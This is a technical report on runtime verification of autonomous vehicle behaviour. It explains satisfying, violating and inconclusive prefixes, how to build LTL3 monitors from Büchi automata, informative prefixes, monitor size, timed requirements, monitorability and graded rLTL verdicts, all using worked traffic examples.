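# Runtime verification of autonomous vehicle behaviour: satisfying, violating and inconclusive prefixes, and how early a monitor can decide

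## Runs, prefixes and the three verdicts

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks a system's behaviour against a precisely stated requirement while the system runs. In an automated car, the monitor reads a stream of measurements such as speed, lane and distance to the vehicle in front. After each new measurement it returns one of three verdicts: the drive has already met the requirement, the drive has already broken it, or the matter is still open. The monitor doesn't need access to the internals of the driving software, which is useful because much of that software now contains learned components whose inner behaviour engineers understand poorly. The theory comes from the verification of computer programs and digital circuits, and researchers have since applied it to traffic rules and driving manoeuvres.

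### What a monitor observes

The measurements depend on the task. In the valet-parking example of *Runtime Monitoring*, a guidance page from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), the monitor receives the position, speed and direction of every other moving object in the parking zone, and the position, speed and turning angle of the car. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses position, heading, speed, steering angle and acceleration, the quantities that matter to the part of Autoware (an open-source driving platform) that keeps a car on its planned path. The monitor may have to calculate other quantities, such as the distance between the car and an obstacle or the lane the car is in, from the positions that a sensor reports. The stream must contain every signal that the requirement mentions, as AIT states, so a monitor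 cannot check a rule about indicators without the indicator signal.

Monitoring needs little computing power. *SENTIL* (2026), a monitoring tool, ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, during two hours of driving in a physical autonomous vehicle. It evaluated 60 requirements 85 times a second, completed all 612,000 cycles on time, and detected 23 violations.

Theorists turn such a stream into a sequence by fixing a finite list of yes-or-no statements, such as "the speed is at most 50 km/h" and "the vehicle is at the stop", and recording which of them hold at each step. They convert real-valued measurements into such statements by comparing them with thresholds. For example, Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, turn the gap between two cars into the statement "the gap is at least 6 m" and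 sample it every half second.

The whole sequence is a *run*. In theory it never ends, since a driving function has no built-in last step. The part observed so far is a *prefix* $u$, and anything that could follow it is a *continuation* $\sigma$. Together they form the run $u\sigma$. Every possible run either meets a *requirement* or breaks it, so we can treat the requirement as the set $L$ of runs that meet it.

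When a property includes a deadline, each event also carries a timestamp. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines an observation as the events so far paired with the current time, which may be later than the last event.

### Always, eventually, until

Requirements in everyday language are too imprecise for a program to check, so engineers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. It has three main operators. "Always *p*" (G *p*) holds if *p* is true at every step. "Eventually *p*" (F *p*) holds if *p* is true at some step. "*p* until *q*" (*p* U *q*) holds if *q* is true at some step and *p* is true at every step before it. "Until" is enough to define the other two, since "eventually *p*" means "true until *p*" and "always *p*" means "not eventually not *p*". Each operator also has a version with a time limit.

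| Operator | Without a time limit | With a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| always | The car never exceeds the speed limit. | The car does not exceed the speed limit during the first 10 minutes. |
| eventually | The shuttle reaches the stop. | The shuttle reaches the stop within 60 seconds. |
| until | The car slows down until the pedestrian is on the sidewalk. | The car slows down until it stands still, which happens within 5 seconds. |

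Both "until" sentences come from *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), a survey that also classifies the logics in use. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds conditions on real-valued signals such as speed. The formal "until" is stricter than the English word because it requires the pedestrian to eventually reach the sidewalk. A car that slows down forever for a pedestrian who never gets there violates the requirement.

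### Satisfying, violating and inconclusive prefixes

A monitor has only the prefix, while the requirement concerns the whole run. The way round this is to consider everything that could still happen. In the wording of Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, a prefix is satisfying "if every continuation satisfies the property", violating if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Formally, a prefix $u$ is

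- *satisfying* if $u\sigma \in L$ for every continuation $\sigma$;
- *violating* if $u\sigma \notin L$ for every continuation $\sigma$;
- *inconclusive* if $u\sigma \in L$ for some continuation $\sigma$ and $u\sigma' \notin L$ for some other continuation $\sigma'$.

The theoretical literature uses other terms for the same division. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) use "good prefixes" for what Grundt and colleagues call satisfying prefixes, and "bad prefixes" for violating ones. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart instead assign a truth value to the formula, which is true on a good prefix, false on a bad one and inconclusive on any other.

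Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor needs a third verdict because one with only "true" and "false" misleads its users. Their example from programming is that no thread may start before initialisation is complete. A similar requirement for a car is that it does not pull out until its indicator is on. Pulling out first violates the requirement, and turning the indicator on first satisfies it, whatever the car does afterwards. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive, since either "true" or "false" would be a guess.

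The word "every" in these definitions matters because the classical theory admits any sequence of steps as a continuation, including ones that no car could drive, such as a jump from 30 to 200 km/h between two samples. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe this as treating the system as a complete black box. Knowledge of the system rules out some continuations, so a prefix that was inconclusive may become satisfying or violating. Bollig gives a toy system in which an error can no longer occur once a certain signal has appeared. A monitor with that knowledge confirms "no error ever occurs" as soon as it reads the signal, while a monitor without it could never confirm the requirement. For a car, the useful knowledge is physical, such as how hard it can brake and how fast it can turn.

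### Why a verdict stands, and when it first falls

Once a prefix is violating, every longer prefix that begins with it is violating too. Suppose $u$ is violating and the monitor then observes a further stretch $v$. If $\sigma$ is any continuation of $uv$, then $v\sigma$ is a continuation of $u$, so the run $uv\sigma$ violates the requirement. The same argument shows that every extension of a satisfying prefix is satisfying. A conclusive verdict is therefore permanent, and the monitor can stop checking that requirement. The proof assumes that the observations are correct, so a verdict based on a faulty speed reading may not hold for the actual run.

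Permanence also determines when an ideal monitor reports. A violating prefix of 300 steps has finitely many beginnings, from the empty one to the full prefix, so there is a shortest violating one, which Kupferman and Vardi call minimal. By permanence, all longer beginnings are violating too. A monitor that follows the three definitions exactly must return "violating" at this minimal prefix, since the definition already applies there, and no correct monitor with the same information could do so sooner. The next section explains how to build such a monitor.

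### One trip, three requirements

For example, a shuttle drives on a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a monitor samples its state every ten seconds. For simplicity, the run consists only of these samples.

| Time | Speed | At the stop | Never exceed 50 km/h | Eventually reach the stop | Reach the stop within 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 km/h | no | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
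| 10 s | 46 km/h | no | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 20 s | 49 km/h | no | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 30 s | 53 km/h | no | violating | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 40 s | 38 km/h | no | violating | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 50 s | 12 km/h | no | violating | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 60 s | 8 km/h | no | violating | inconclusive | violating |
| 70 s | 0 km/h | yes | violating | satisfying | violating |

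The verdict on "Never exceed 50 km/h" is inconclusive for the first 20 seconds, because the shuttle could go on at 40 or speed up to 60. The sample at 30 seconds is 53 km/h, which violates the rule whatever the shuttle does next. Had the shuttle stayed below the limit, the monitor would have kept returning "inconclusive" for as long as it ran, because the shuttle could still speed later. If the rule applies only for a fixed period, the monitor can eventually confirm it. As Kenwright and colleagues point out, a single false sample refutes a bounded "always" at once, but a monitor can confirm it only when the window closes.

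The reverse holds for "eventually reach the stop", which a prefix can satisfy but never violate. The prefix becomes satisfying when the shuttle arrives at 70 seconds. Until the shuttle arrives, the prefix is inconclusive however long the wait, because a shuttle that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive in the next minute.

"Reach the stop within 60 s" can be satisfied or violated. Here the deadline passes and the verdict is "violating"; arrival at 50 seconds would have made it "satisfying" at that moment. The verdict can change at 60 seconds without any event occurring. A monitor that ran only when an event arrived would miss this change, so Grosen and colleagues include the current time in the observation. In their example, an event *a* must occur within the first 10 time units and an event *b* must not occur during the first 20. After *a* at time 3 and an unrelated event at time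 7, the verdict at time 7 is inconclusive. By time 22 it is satisfying, although no further event has occurred.

For a monitor that reads samples, the shortest violating prefix for the 60-second deadline ends at the sample taken at 60 seconds. But if the monitor reads timestamped events in continuous time, an arrival stamped exactly 60 could still come in at that instant, so the observation is violating at every moment after 60 seconds and there is no first such moment. The difference is negligible for engineering purposes.

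The three requirements illustrate two classes common in the literature. A requirement is a *safety* requirement if every run that breaks it has a violating prefix, and a *co-safety* requirement if every run that meets it has a satisfying prefix. The speed limit is only a safety requirement. Eventual arrival is only a co-safety requirement, because a shuttle that circles forever breaks it, yet no prefix of that run is violating. Arrival within 60 seconds belongs to both classes.

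"Safety" in this sense has little to do with danger. Mehdipour and colleagues give "stay in lane for all times" as a safety specification, although a car about to turn left may properly change lanes. A requirement in one class can also receive the opposite verdict. The indicator rule above is co-safety, because any run that meets it does so at a definite step, but the car can still violate it in finite time by pulling out too soon. Some requirements, such as "Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk", belong to neither class. No prefix can satisfy this one, because another pedestrian may always step out, and a car that slows down forever for a pedestrian who never reaches the sidewalk violates it without ever producing a violating prefix. A monitor can still detect the more ordinary violation, in which the car stops slowing down while she is on the road.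 For some other requirements, every prefix is inconclusive.

### Monitoring beside model checking and testing

Model checking examines every run that a mathematical model of a system allows, so its result covers drives that have never taken place. However, it needs an accurate model, and there are often too many states for a computer to explore. A monitor examines only one run. Bauer and colleagues describe model checking as checking whether one set of runs lies inside another, and monitoring as checking whether a single run belongs to a set. For most logics, monitoring is a far easier problem, and it can be applied to a black box.

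Testing is closer to monitoring, since both cover only the runs that somebody performs, but a tester must also choose the inputs. Many tests include an oracle, a program that judges the outputs. An oracle is in effect a monitor, except that engineers usually write oracles by hand and generate monitors from formulas. AIT warns that analysing individual traces, as both methods do, cannot by itself give confidence that a system is correct, since a vehicle that obeys the law on a thousand drives may still break it on the next.

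The methods combine well. Ishii used a proof assistant to prove that a simplified model of the Autoware controller brings the car close to its target point on the planned path, and then checked recorded simulator runs of the actual software against the model's assumptions. In those runs the software came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target position and 0.8 m/s of its target speed. The proof covers every run of the model, but the monitor checks whether the software behaves like the model only for the recorded runs.

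Ishii's monitoring is *offline*, meaning that it works on a finished recording, while *online* monitoring works on a run as it unfolds. Mehdipour and colleagues call online monitoring prevalent in autonomous driving, and their table of the literature lists seven online studies and four offline ones. Three years later, Kenwright and colleagues looked at tools for signal temporal logic in general and found that most still work on recorded or simulated signals. The two statements are compatible, but the second is a reason to check whether any given monitor has ever run in a moving car.

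Early verdicts are useful in online monitoring. Mehdipour and colleagues note that an offline verdict may come too late for the system to recover or shut down. In development, early verdicts mainly save money. Test runs of driving functions are expensive, and Grundt and colleagues propose ending a run as soon as the verdict is conclusive, whether satisfying or violating. A prompt violating verdict also marks the point in the recording where the requirement could no longer be satisfied, which helps engineers look for the cause. Grundt and colleagues also suggest that a monitor on the road could warn the driver or trigger a change in the level of automation. These were proposals in 2022, when they had tried the method on a few simulated runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* (Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) takes the work further.

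For prevention, the choice of requirement matters as much as the speed of the monitor. Without a model of the vehicle, a monitor for "never collide" returns its violating verdict at the collision, which is the earliest moment the definition allows. Engineers who want time to react can monitor a requirement that is violated sooner, such as keeping a two-second following distance, or build the car's physical limits into the monitor.

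## How to build a monitor that decides at the earliest event

A prefix has infinitely many continuations, so a monitor cannot try them one by one. It only has to determine whether at least one continuation satisfies the requirement and whether at least one violates it.

| Can the run still meet it? | Can the run still break it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inconclusive |
| yes | no | satisfying |
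| no | yes | violating |

At least one answer is always yes, because every continuation either satisfies or violates the property. Bauer and colleagues build a small machine for each question, run the two side by side and determine the verdict from both results. They call LTL with these three verdicts LTL₃.

### Büchi automata

Both machines begin as Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton has at least one initial state, some accepting states, and transitions that each carry a condition on the current step. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a sequence if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite sequence has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if some path from an initial state follows the sequence step by step and visits an accepting state infinitely often.

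The word "some" is there because the automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that the same step can allow several transitions from one state. *Efficient Monitoring of ω-languages* (d'Amorim and Roșu, 2005) gives the example of the set of sequences of *a* and *b* in which *a* occurs only finitely often. For a car, this could be "from some point on, the car stays in its lane". The automaton has a first state that allows every step, and an accepting second state that allows only steps in the lane. A path may move to the second state at any step in the lane, and the automaton accepts the run if at least one such path can stay there forever. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly these runs.

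Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that meet it.

### From formula to monitor

The construction then has six steps.

1. Write down the requirement $\varphi$ and its negation $\neg\varphi$.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. Negating the formula first avoids having to complement an automaton, which is much harder.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which an accepting path exists. These are the states from which one can reach a loop that contains an accepting state. Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding loops in a graph, does this in time proportional to the size of the automaton.
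4. Discard the old accepting states and let the marked states take their place, in an ordinary automaton for finite sequences. This automaton accepts a prefix exactly when the prefix has a continuation that the Büchi automaton would accept.
5. Make both automata deterministic with the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is the set of all states that the old one could have reached on the same prefix, and it is accepting if it contains at least one marked state.
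6. Combine the two automata so that they read each step together, give every pair of states the verdict from the table above, and merge the pairs that behave alike.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent, but every automaton for finite sequences has one.

### The pull-out rule, worked through

The rule "do not pull out until the indicator is on" is the formula ¬pull_out U indicator. At each step the car may pull out or not, and its indicator may be on or off, which gives four possible observations. Steps 1 and 2 produce these two automata:

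| Automaton | From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| requirement | Waiting | Waiting | the car does not pull out |
| requirement | Waiting | Signalled | the indicator is on |
| requirement | Signalled | Signalled | none |
| negation | Unsignalled | Unsignalled | the indicator is off |
| negation | Unsignalled | Too early | the car pulls out with the indicator off |
| negation | Too early | Too early | none |

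The initial states are Waiting and Unsignalled. In the automaton for the requirement, only Signalled is accepting. In the automaton for the negation, both states are accepting, since a run can break the rule by pulling out too soon or by never signalling.

Step 3 marks all four states. Signalled, Unsignalled and Too early are accepting and have loops of their own, and Waiting leads to Signalled.

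In step 5 the automaton for the requirement starts in the set {Waiting}. If the indicator comes on while the car stays in its lane, both transitions out of Waiting apply, and the next set is {Waiting, Signalled}. If the car pulls out with the indicator off, neither applies and the next set is empty. An empty set contains no marked state, so the run can no longer meet the requirement. The automaton for the negation works the other way round: its set becomes empty when the indicator comes on before the car has pulled out. (Bauer and colleagues describe their version of the two automata as deterministic from the start, which is true only if the loop at Waiting also requires the indicator to be off.)

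Step 6 gives five reachable pairs, which minimisation merges into three states:

| State | Verdict | Car stays, indicator off | Indicator on | Car pulls out, indicator off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (initial) | inconclusive | Open | Met | Broken |
| Met | satisfying | Met | Met | Met |
| Broken | violating | Broken | Broken | Broken |

On three short traces, the monitor returns the following verdicts.

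| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | car stays, indicator off: inconclusive | indicator on: satisfying | car pulls out: satisfying |
| B | car stays, indicator off: inconclusive | car pulls out, indicator off: violating | indicator on: violating |
| C | car stays, indicator off: inconclusive | car stays, indicator off: inconclusive | car stays, indicator off: inconclusive |

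A car that pulls out and signals in the same step satisfies the formula, because "until" forbids pulling out only *before* the step with the indicator. With coarse sampling, a car that pulls out just before signalling could therefore pass. An engineer who wants the signal strictly first can write ¬pull_out U (indicator ∧ ¬pull_out) instead. The formula also covers only one manoeuvre, so the monitor must restart for each lane change.

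### A car that never signals

If trace C goes on forever, it violates the formal "until" without ever producing a violating prefix, like the car that slows down forever for a pedestrian. The monitor therefore stays in Open.

Most people would say that this car has done nothing wrong. The weak "until" operator, written W, fits their reading. "*p* W *q*" means "*p* until *q*, or always *p*", so a car that neither signals nor pulls out meets the rule.

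The construction returns the same monitor for the weak version. In the Büchi automata, Waiting becomes an accepting state, because a run may now remain there forever, and Unsignalled is no longer accepting. Waiting already had a mark, and Unsignalled keeps its mark because it leads to Too early. Steps 4 to 6 use only the marks, so they produce the same three states and the same verdicts.

With the weak "until", every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, so a run that never receives a violating verdict has met the rule. With the strong "until", such a run may have broken it. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives a similar example, in which a light must stay red until it turns green. A light that stays red forever triggers no violation, because the monitor in effect checks the weak version. If the awaited event has to happen, engineers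 should give it a deadline.

### Why the verdict is never late

The previous section showed that a monitor that exactly follows the three definitions reports at the shortest possible prefix. The remaining step is to prove that the monitor built in this section follows them.

Let $S$ be the set of states that the Büchi automaton for the requirement can reach on a prefix $u$. If $S$ contains a marked state, an accepting path starts there, and the steps along that path form a continuation that makes the whole run meet the requirement. Conversely, if some continuation $\sigma$ makes $u\sigma$ meet the requirement, the Büchi automaton has an accepting path for $u\sigma$. After the steps of $u$, this path is at a state in $S$, which step 3 marked because the rest of the path is accepting. So $S$ contains a marked state exactly when the run can still meet the requirement. The same argument with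 $\neg\varphi$ shows that the other automaton correctly determines whether the run can still break the requirement.

The verdict is therefore correct on every prefix, including the shortest violating or satisfying one. The proof applies to every kind of formula, including those for requirements that are neither safety nor co-safety.

Bauer and colleagues point out that the minimised monitor is also the smallest deterministic machine that can check its property.

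"Earliest" here means the earliest event at which a monitor can decide without a model of the car. Bollig gives a version of the construction that also takes such a model as input.

### Monitors for violations alone

A monitor that reports only violations needs just one of the two automata, and d'Amorim and Roșu had already built such a monitor. They delete every state from which no accepting path exists, then ignore the acceptance condition and track the set of states the automaton could be in. The monitor reports a violation when this set becomes empty, which they prove happens exactly at the shortest violating prefix. A second monitor, run on the negated formula, detects satisfaction.

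Their monitor also has a special state, *neverViolate*, which replaces all states from which no violation can follow in finite time. Once the monitor reaches it, monitoring can stop. For one formula in their tests, this shrank the monitor from 12 states and 51 transitions to a single state. But *neverViolate* doesn't distinguish a run that has met the requirement from one that will never get a verdict. For "eventually reach the stop", the monitor shrinks to this one state, which doesn't change when the shuttle arrives. Bauer and colleagues keep the two situations separate, which a test engineer needs to end a successful run early.

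The 2005 work also accounts for the time spent evaluating the basic statements, which LTL₃ leaves out and which can exceed the time spent running the automaton. In a car, deciding whether an object is a cyclist takes longer than comparing the speed with a limit. d'Amorim and Roșu arrange the tests in each state as a decision tree, using estimates of how long each test takes and how often it comes out true. In their example, three tests take 10, 5 and 20 units of time. A tree that begins with the fastest test has an expected time of 30 units, compared with 35 for always running all three.

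### Informative prefixes

Some monitors report violations later than they could because they wait for what Kupferman and Vardi call an *informative* prefix, one that is enough to establish the violation by checking the formula part by part.

The check works like a to-do list that starts with the negated requirement. At each observed step, the items on the list have to hold:

- A basic statement such as "the car brakes" must be true at this step, and then leaves the list.
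- For "*p* and *q*" both parts go on the list, and for "*p* or *q*" one of them is enough.
- "Next *p*" puts *p* on the list for the following step.
- "*p* until *q*" leaves the list if *q* holds now. Otherwise *p* must hold now, and "*p* until *q*" moves to the following step.

The prefix is informative if some way of working through the list leaves it empty after the last step. For a prefix of $n$ steps, the check takes time proportional to $n$ times the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi apply the check to both the requirement and its negation to get three answers, which they call fail, pass and undetermined.

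For most everyday requirements, the check decides at the earliest possible event. The negation of "never exceed 50 km/h" is "eventually exceed 50 km/h". The check carries this item from step to step until a sample of 53 km/h satisfies it and removes it, so the shortest violating prefix is informative.

No run can satisfy "brake at the next step and do not brake at the next step", so even the empty prefix is violating. In the LTL₃ construction, the Büchi automaton for this formula has no accepting path, so step 3 marks nothing and the monitor returns "violating" before the car has taken a step. The to-do list, however, begins with "at the next step the car does not brake, or at the next step it brakes". The first observed step only moves one of these statements to the second step, where the car's behaviour settles it. The prefix therefore becomes informative only after two steps, whatever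 the car does.

### When two traffic rules conflict

Two sensible rules can add up to that requirement, even though nobody would write it as a single rule. Suppose one rule is "if the light is red, brake at the next step" and another is "if a vehicle is close behind, do not brake at the next step". When the light is red and a vehicle is close behind, the car can no longer obey both. An LTL₃ monitor for the two rules together reports this at once. A monitor that waits for an informative prefix reports it one step later, when the car has already broken one of the rules.

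One step may be only a tenth of a second, but the delay grows with the time spans in the rules. Suppose one rule requires the car to stop within the next 3 seconds and another forbids it to stop for the next 5. The rules conflict from the start, but a prefix becomes informative only when the car stops or the 3 seconds run out. In 3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 m. An immediate verdict would let the driving software decide which rule takes priority while it can still obey either one. It would also show the engineers that the rules are at fault, not the driving.

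This works only if the monitor checks the rules jointly. If each rule has its own monitor, both monitors correctly return "inconclusive" when the rules conflict, because the car can still obey either rule by itself.

Kupferman and Vardi expect such cases to be rare. They call a safety formula *intentionally safe* if all its violating prefixes are informative. It is *accidentally safe* if some are not, but every violating run eventually has an informative prefix, and *pathologically safe* if some violating run never has one. Bauer and colleagues give "always (*p* or eventually false)" as an example of a pathologically safe formula. It means the same as "always *p*", but its negation puts "always true" on the to-do list, where it stays forever. Kupferman and Vardi think accidentally and pathologically safe formulas contain redundancy that their writer would want to remove. This is a fair point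 about a formula with a single author, but it is weaker for traffic rules, which different people write separately and engineers then combine, so a contradiction may not be visible in any one rule.

There is something to be said for waiting, though. An informative prefix explains itself, and Bauer and colleagues concede that users may find it harder to understand why a prefix is violating if it is not informative. They still prefer the earlier report, and for a moving car that seems the right choice, since the explanation can follow later. (In one passage they list the monitor of d'Amorim and Roșu among those that detect only informative prefixes. This is a slip: the 2005 proof covers all shortest violating prefixes, as they themselves acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.)

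### How large the monitor gets

The monitor for a formula of length $n$ may have as many as $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. In the worst case, step 2 produces an automaton exponentially larger than the formula. Step 5 can then add a second exponential, since $m$ states have $2^m$ subsets.

No construction can keep the monitor small for every formula. Kupferman and Vardi prove that for some safety formulas of length $n$, any automaton that accepts exactly the violating prefixes needs at least $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$ states. For example, suppose a car park barrier reads a $k$-bit ticket code from every car that enters, and the first car to leave must show a code that the barrier has already read. A deterministic monitor has to record which of the $2^k$ codes have come in, so it needs a different state for each of the $2^{2^k}$ possible sets of codes. With $k = 5$ there are 32 codes and more than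 four billion sets, while the length of the formula grows only with the square of $k$.

Practical formulas rarely look like this. Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on Dwyer and colleagues' 1999 collection of specification patterns, which was based on a survey of requirements for concurrent and reactive systems. Typical patterns are precedence ("*P* must always be preceded by *Q*"), which resembles the pull-out rule, and response ("*P* must always be followed by *Q*"). Of 447 specifications, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of these were usable formulas.

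- For 43 formulas, the monitor had a single state with the verdict "inconclusive", because no prefix can ever decide them.
- For the other 54, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, with no sign of exponential growth.
- The monitor always had fewer states than the two Büchi automata from which it came, and sometimes far fewer.
- Almost all monitors had a total of fewer than 100 states and transitions.

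If a monitor does become too large to store, the software can postpone step 5. It keeps the two nondeterministic automata and updates the sets of reachable states as the run unfolds. This avoids the second exponential increase in size but takes more work at each step. Bauer and colleagues implemented this variant too. They advise against also postponing the translation into Büchi automata, because those automata were much larger than the finished monitors.

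These measurements are good evidence that the double exponential is seldom a problem for requirements about the order of events. They are weaker evidence about traffic rules, because many of those contain deadlines, and LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps. At ten samples per second, a monitor for "reach the stop within 60 s" needs about 600 states to count the steps.

### Requirements with clock times

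For deadlines, Bauer and colleagues use timed LTL (TLTL), in which every event carries a timestamp. TLTL extends LTL with conditions that the time since the last event *a*, or the time until the next one, lies in a given interval. "Whenever the car asks the driver to take over, the driver responds within 10 seconds" becomes "always, if there is a request, the time until the next response is between 0 and 10 seconds". The three verdicts are defined as before, except that continuations consist of timestamped events. The construction again uses one automaton for the requirement and one for its negation. Both are event-clock automata, which have two clocks for each event, one for the time since its last occurrence and one for the time until its next.

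The second clock is difficult to handle because the time of the next response is not yet known. The monitor therefore stores an interval instead of a single value. When a transition requires a response within 10 seconds, the monitor records the interval from 0 to 10 and shortens it as time passes. If a later transition adds another condition on the same response, the monitor keeps only the overlap between the two intervals. If the interval becomes empty, that path through the automaton is impossible and the monitor drops it.

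Marking the states also becomes harder, because whether an accepting path exists now depends on the clock values, and there are infinitely many of them. The construction groups these values into finitely many classes, computes the answer for each class in advance and stores it in a table that the monitor reads.

An example from the paper, the timed counterpart of the two conflicting traffic rules, shows that verdicts still come early. An acknowledgement must follow a first request in less than 2 time units, and it must come more than 1 time unit after a second request. Suppose the first request arrives at time 0 and the second at time 1.2. The acknowledgement would then have to come both before time 2 and after time 2.2, which is impossible, so the monitor returns "violating" at time 1.2, before any acknowledgement has come.

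Bauer and colleagues prove that the timed construction is correct, but their size measurements cover only LTL. TLTL works with events, not continuous signals, so a quantity such as speed has to be expressed as events like "the speed rises above 50 km/h". The verdicts depend only on the events received so far, so the monitor misses a deadline that passes without an event. Grosen and colleagues close this gap by observing the current time.

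## Requirements that never get a verdict, and how long others must wait

The monitor from the previous section gives its verdict as early as possible, but for some requirements it never reaches one. An example is "whenever the car is blocked, it eventually moves on", or G (blocked → F moves). After any prefix, however long, the car could move on and never meet another obstacle, which would satisfy the requirement, or it could get stuck forever, which would violate it. Every prefix is therefore inconclusive, and the minimised monitor has only one state.

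More driving doesn't change this, because a car that has got past a hundred obstacles may get permanently stuck behind the next one. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, make the same argument about the textbook requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant".

### Strong and weak monitorability

Pnueli and Zaks, in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (2006), introduced a formal test for whether monitoring is still worthwhile. A requirement is monitorable after a prefix $u$ if there is some finite stretch $v$ such that $uv$ is satisfying or violating. If there is no such $v$, Bauer and colleagues call $u$ an *ugly* prefix, to go with the good and bad ones. A requirement is then

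- *strongly monitorable* if it is monitorable after every prefix, so that it has no ugly prefixes;
- *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix is satisfying or violating.

Bauer and colleagues use "monitorable" for the strong form. The weak form came later. Grosen and colleagues credit it to Chen and colleagues (2018) and to Peled and Havelund (2019), who noticed that some requirements are still useful to monitor even though they are not monitorable in the strong sense.

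| Requirement | Strongly monitorable | Weakly monitorable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car never exceeds 50 km/h. | yes | yes | After any prefix, a sample above 50 km/h would give a violating verdict. |
| If the trip starts in automated mode, the car eventually moves on whenever it is blocked. | no | yes | A trip that starts in manual mode satisfies the requirement at once. After an automated start, every prefix is ugly. |
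| Whenever the car is blocked, it eventually moves on. | no | no | Every prefix is ugly. |

Every extension of an ugly prefix is ugly too, so a monitor that has reached one can stop.

Even the strong form guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, and a car that obeys the speed limit for ten years still won't have received one. Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every satisfaction. The untimed requirements in this report meet that definition exactly when they are safety or co-safety requirements.

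Strong monitorability covers more than those two classes. The pedestrian rule from the first section, "whenever a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk", belongs to neither. It is still strongly monitorable, because after any prefix a pedestrian could step out and the car could fail to slow down, which would violate the rule. Bauer and colleagues use a more artificial formula to prove the same point and to correct what they call a popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties.

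However, a run can break the pedestrian rule without ever receiving a violating verdict, which cannot happen with a safety requirement. The same is true of the strong "until" in the previous section.

### Where the 44% comes from

Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, cite a striking figure from Bauer and colleagues: 44% of the formulas in their experiments were not monitorable. The figure refers to the 97 usable LTL formulas from the previous section, 43 of which had a monitor that could only return "inconclusive". (One passage in the paper by Bauer and colleagues has 44 out of 97. This must be a slip, since they count 54 monitorable formulas.)

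So the 44% does not refer to the whole of Dwyer and colleagues' collection, and it is weak evidence about traffic rules. The collection's response pattern, "*P* must always be followed by *Q*", has the same form as the blocked-car requirement. Many traffic rules concern speeds, distances and signals, and a car breaks those at a definite moment.

The 43 formulas were not even weakly monitorable and the other 54 were all strongly monitorable, so no formula in this collection was weakly but not strongly monitorable.

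### Adding a deadline

The simplest remedy is to change the requirement to "whenever the car is blocked, it moves on within 60 seconds". A monitor can then report a violation as soon as a blockage has lasted more than 60 seconds. It still can't report satisfaction, because the car may always be blocked again.

Amara and colleagues give a rule for recognising which timed formulas benefit in this way. It applies to metric temporal logic (MTL) and involves counting negations. First write the formula with "until" as its only temporal operator:

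$$\neg\,(\text{true U } (\text{blocked} \wedge \neg\,(\text{true U moves})))$$

The next step is to count the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation, and if they are all even, a monitor can detect every satisfaction. Here the outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the counts guarantee neither. If the inner "until" had a limit of 60 seconds, only the outer one would need to be considered. Its count is odd, so a monitor could detect every violation.

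The drawback of a time limit is that somebody has to choose it. A car that waits three minutes at a level crossing has done nothing wrong, but it violates a 60-second limit. A ten-minute limit allows for the crossing, but a stuck car can then block the road for ten minutes before the monitor reports it. Engineers can write exceptions for crossings and traffic jams if the monitor receives signals that identify them.

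### Graded verdicts

Mascle and colleagues leave the formula as it is and change the verdict. They use robust LTL (rLTL), a logic by Tabuada and Neider that distinguishes small violations from large ones. Their example is a drone that should remain stable throughout its mission. In ordinary LTL, one shaky moment during take-off violates "always stable", and the monitor has nothing more to report. In rLTL, the value of a run consists of four bits:

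| Bit | The bit is 1 if the drone is stable |
|---|---|
| 1 | at every step |
| 2 | at all but finitely many steps |
| 3 | at infinitely many steps |
| 4 | at one step or more |

Each condition implies the one below it, so a complete run has one of five values: 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 or 0000. A monitor has only a prefix, so it gives each bit a separate verdict, which is "?" until the bit is certain and then 1 or 0.

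| Drone so far | Output |
|---|---|
| not yet started | ???? |
| always unstable | 0??? |
| always stable | ???1 |
| sometimes stable, sometimes unstable | 0??1 |

If the take-off is shaky, the output goes from ???? to 0???, and the operator can respond. Once the drone steadies, the output becomes 0??1, where the first bit is still 0 because a decided bit never changes.

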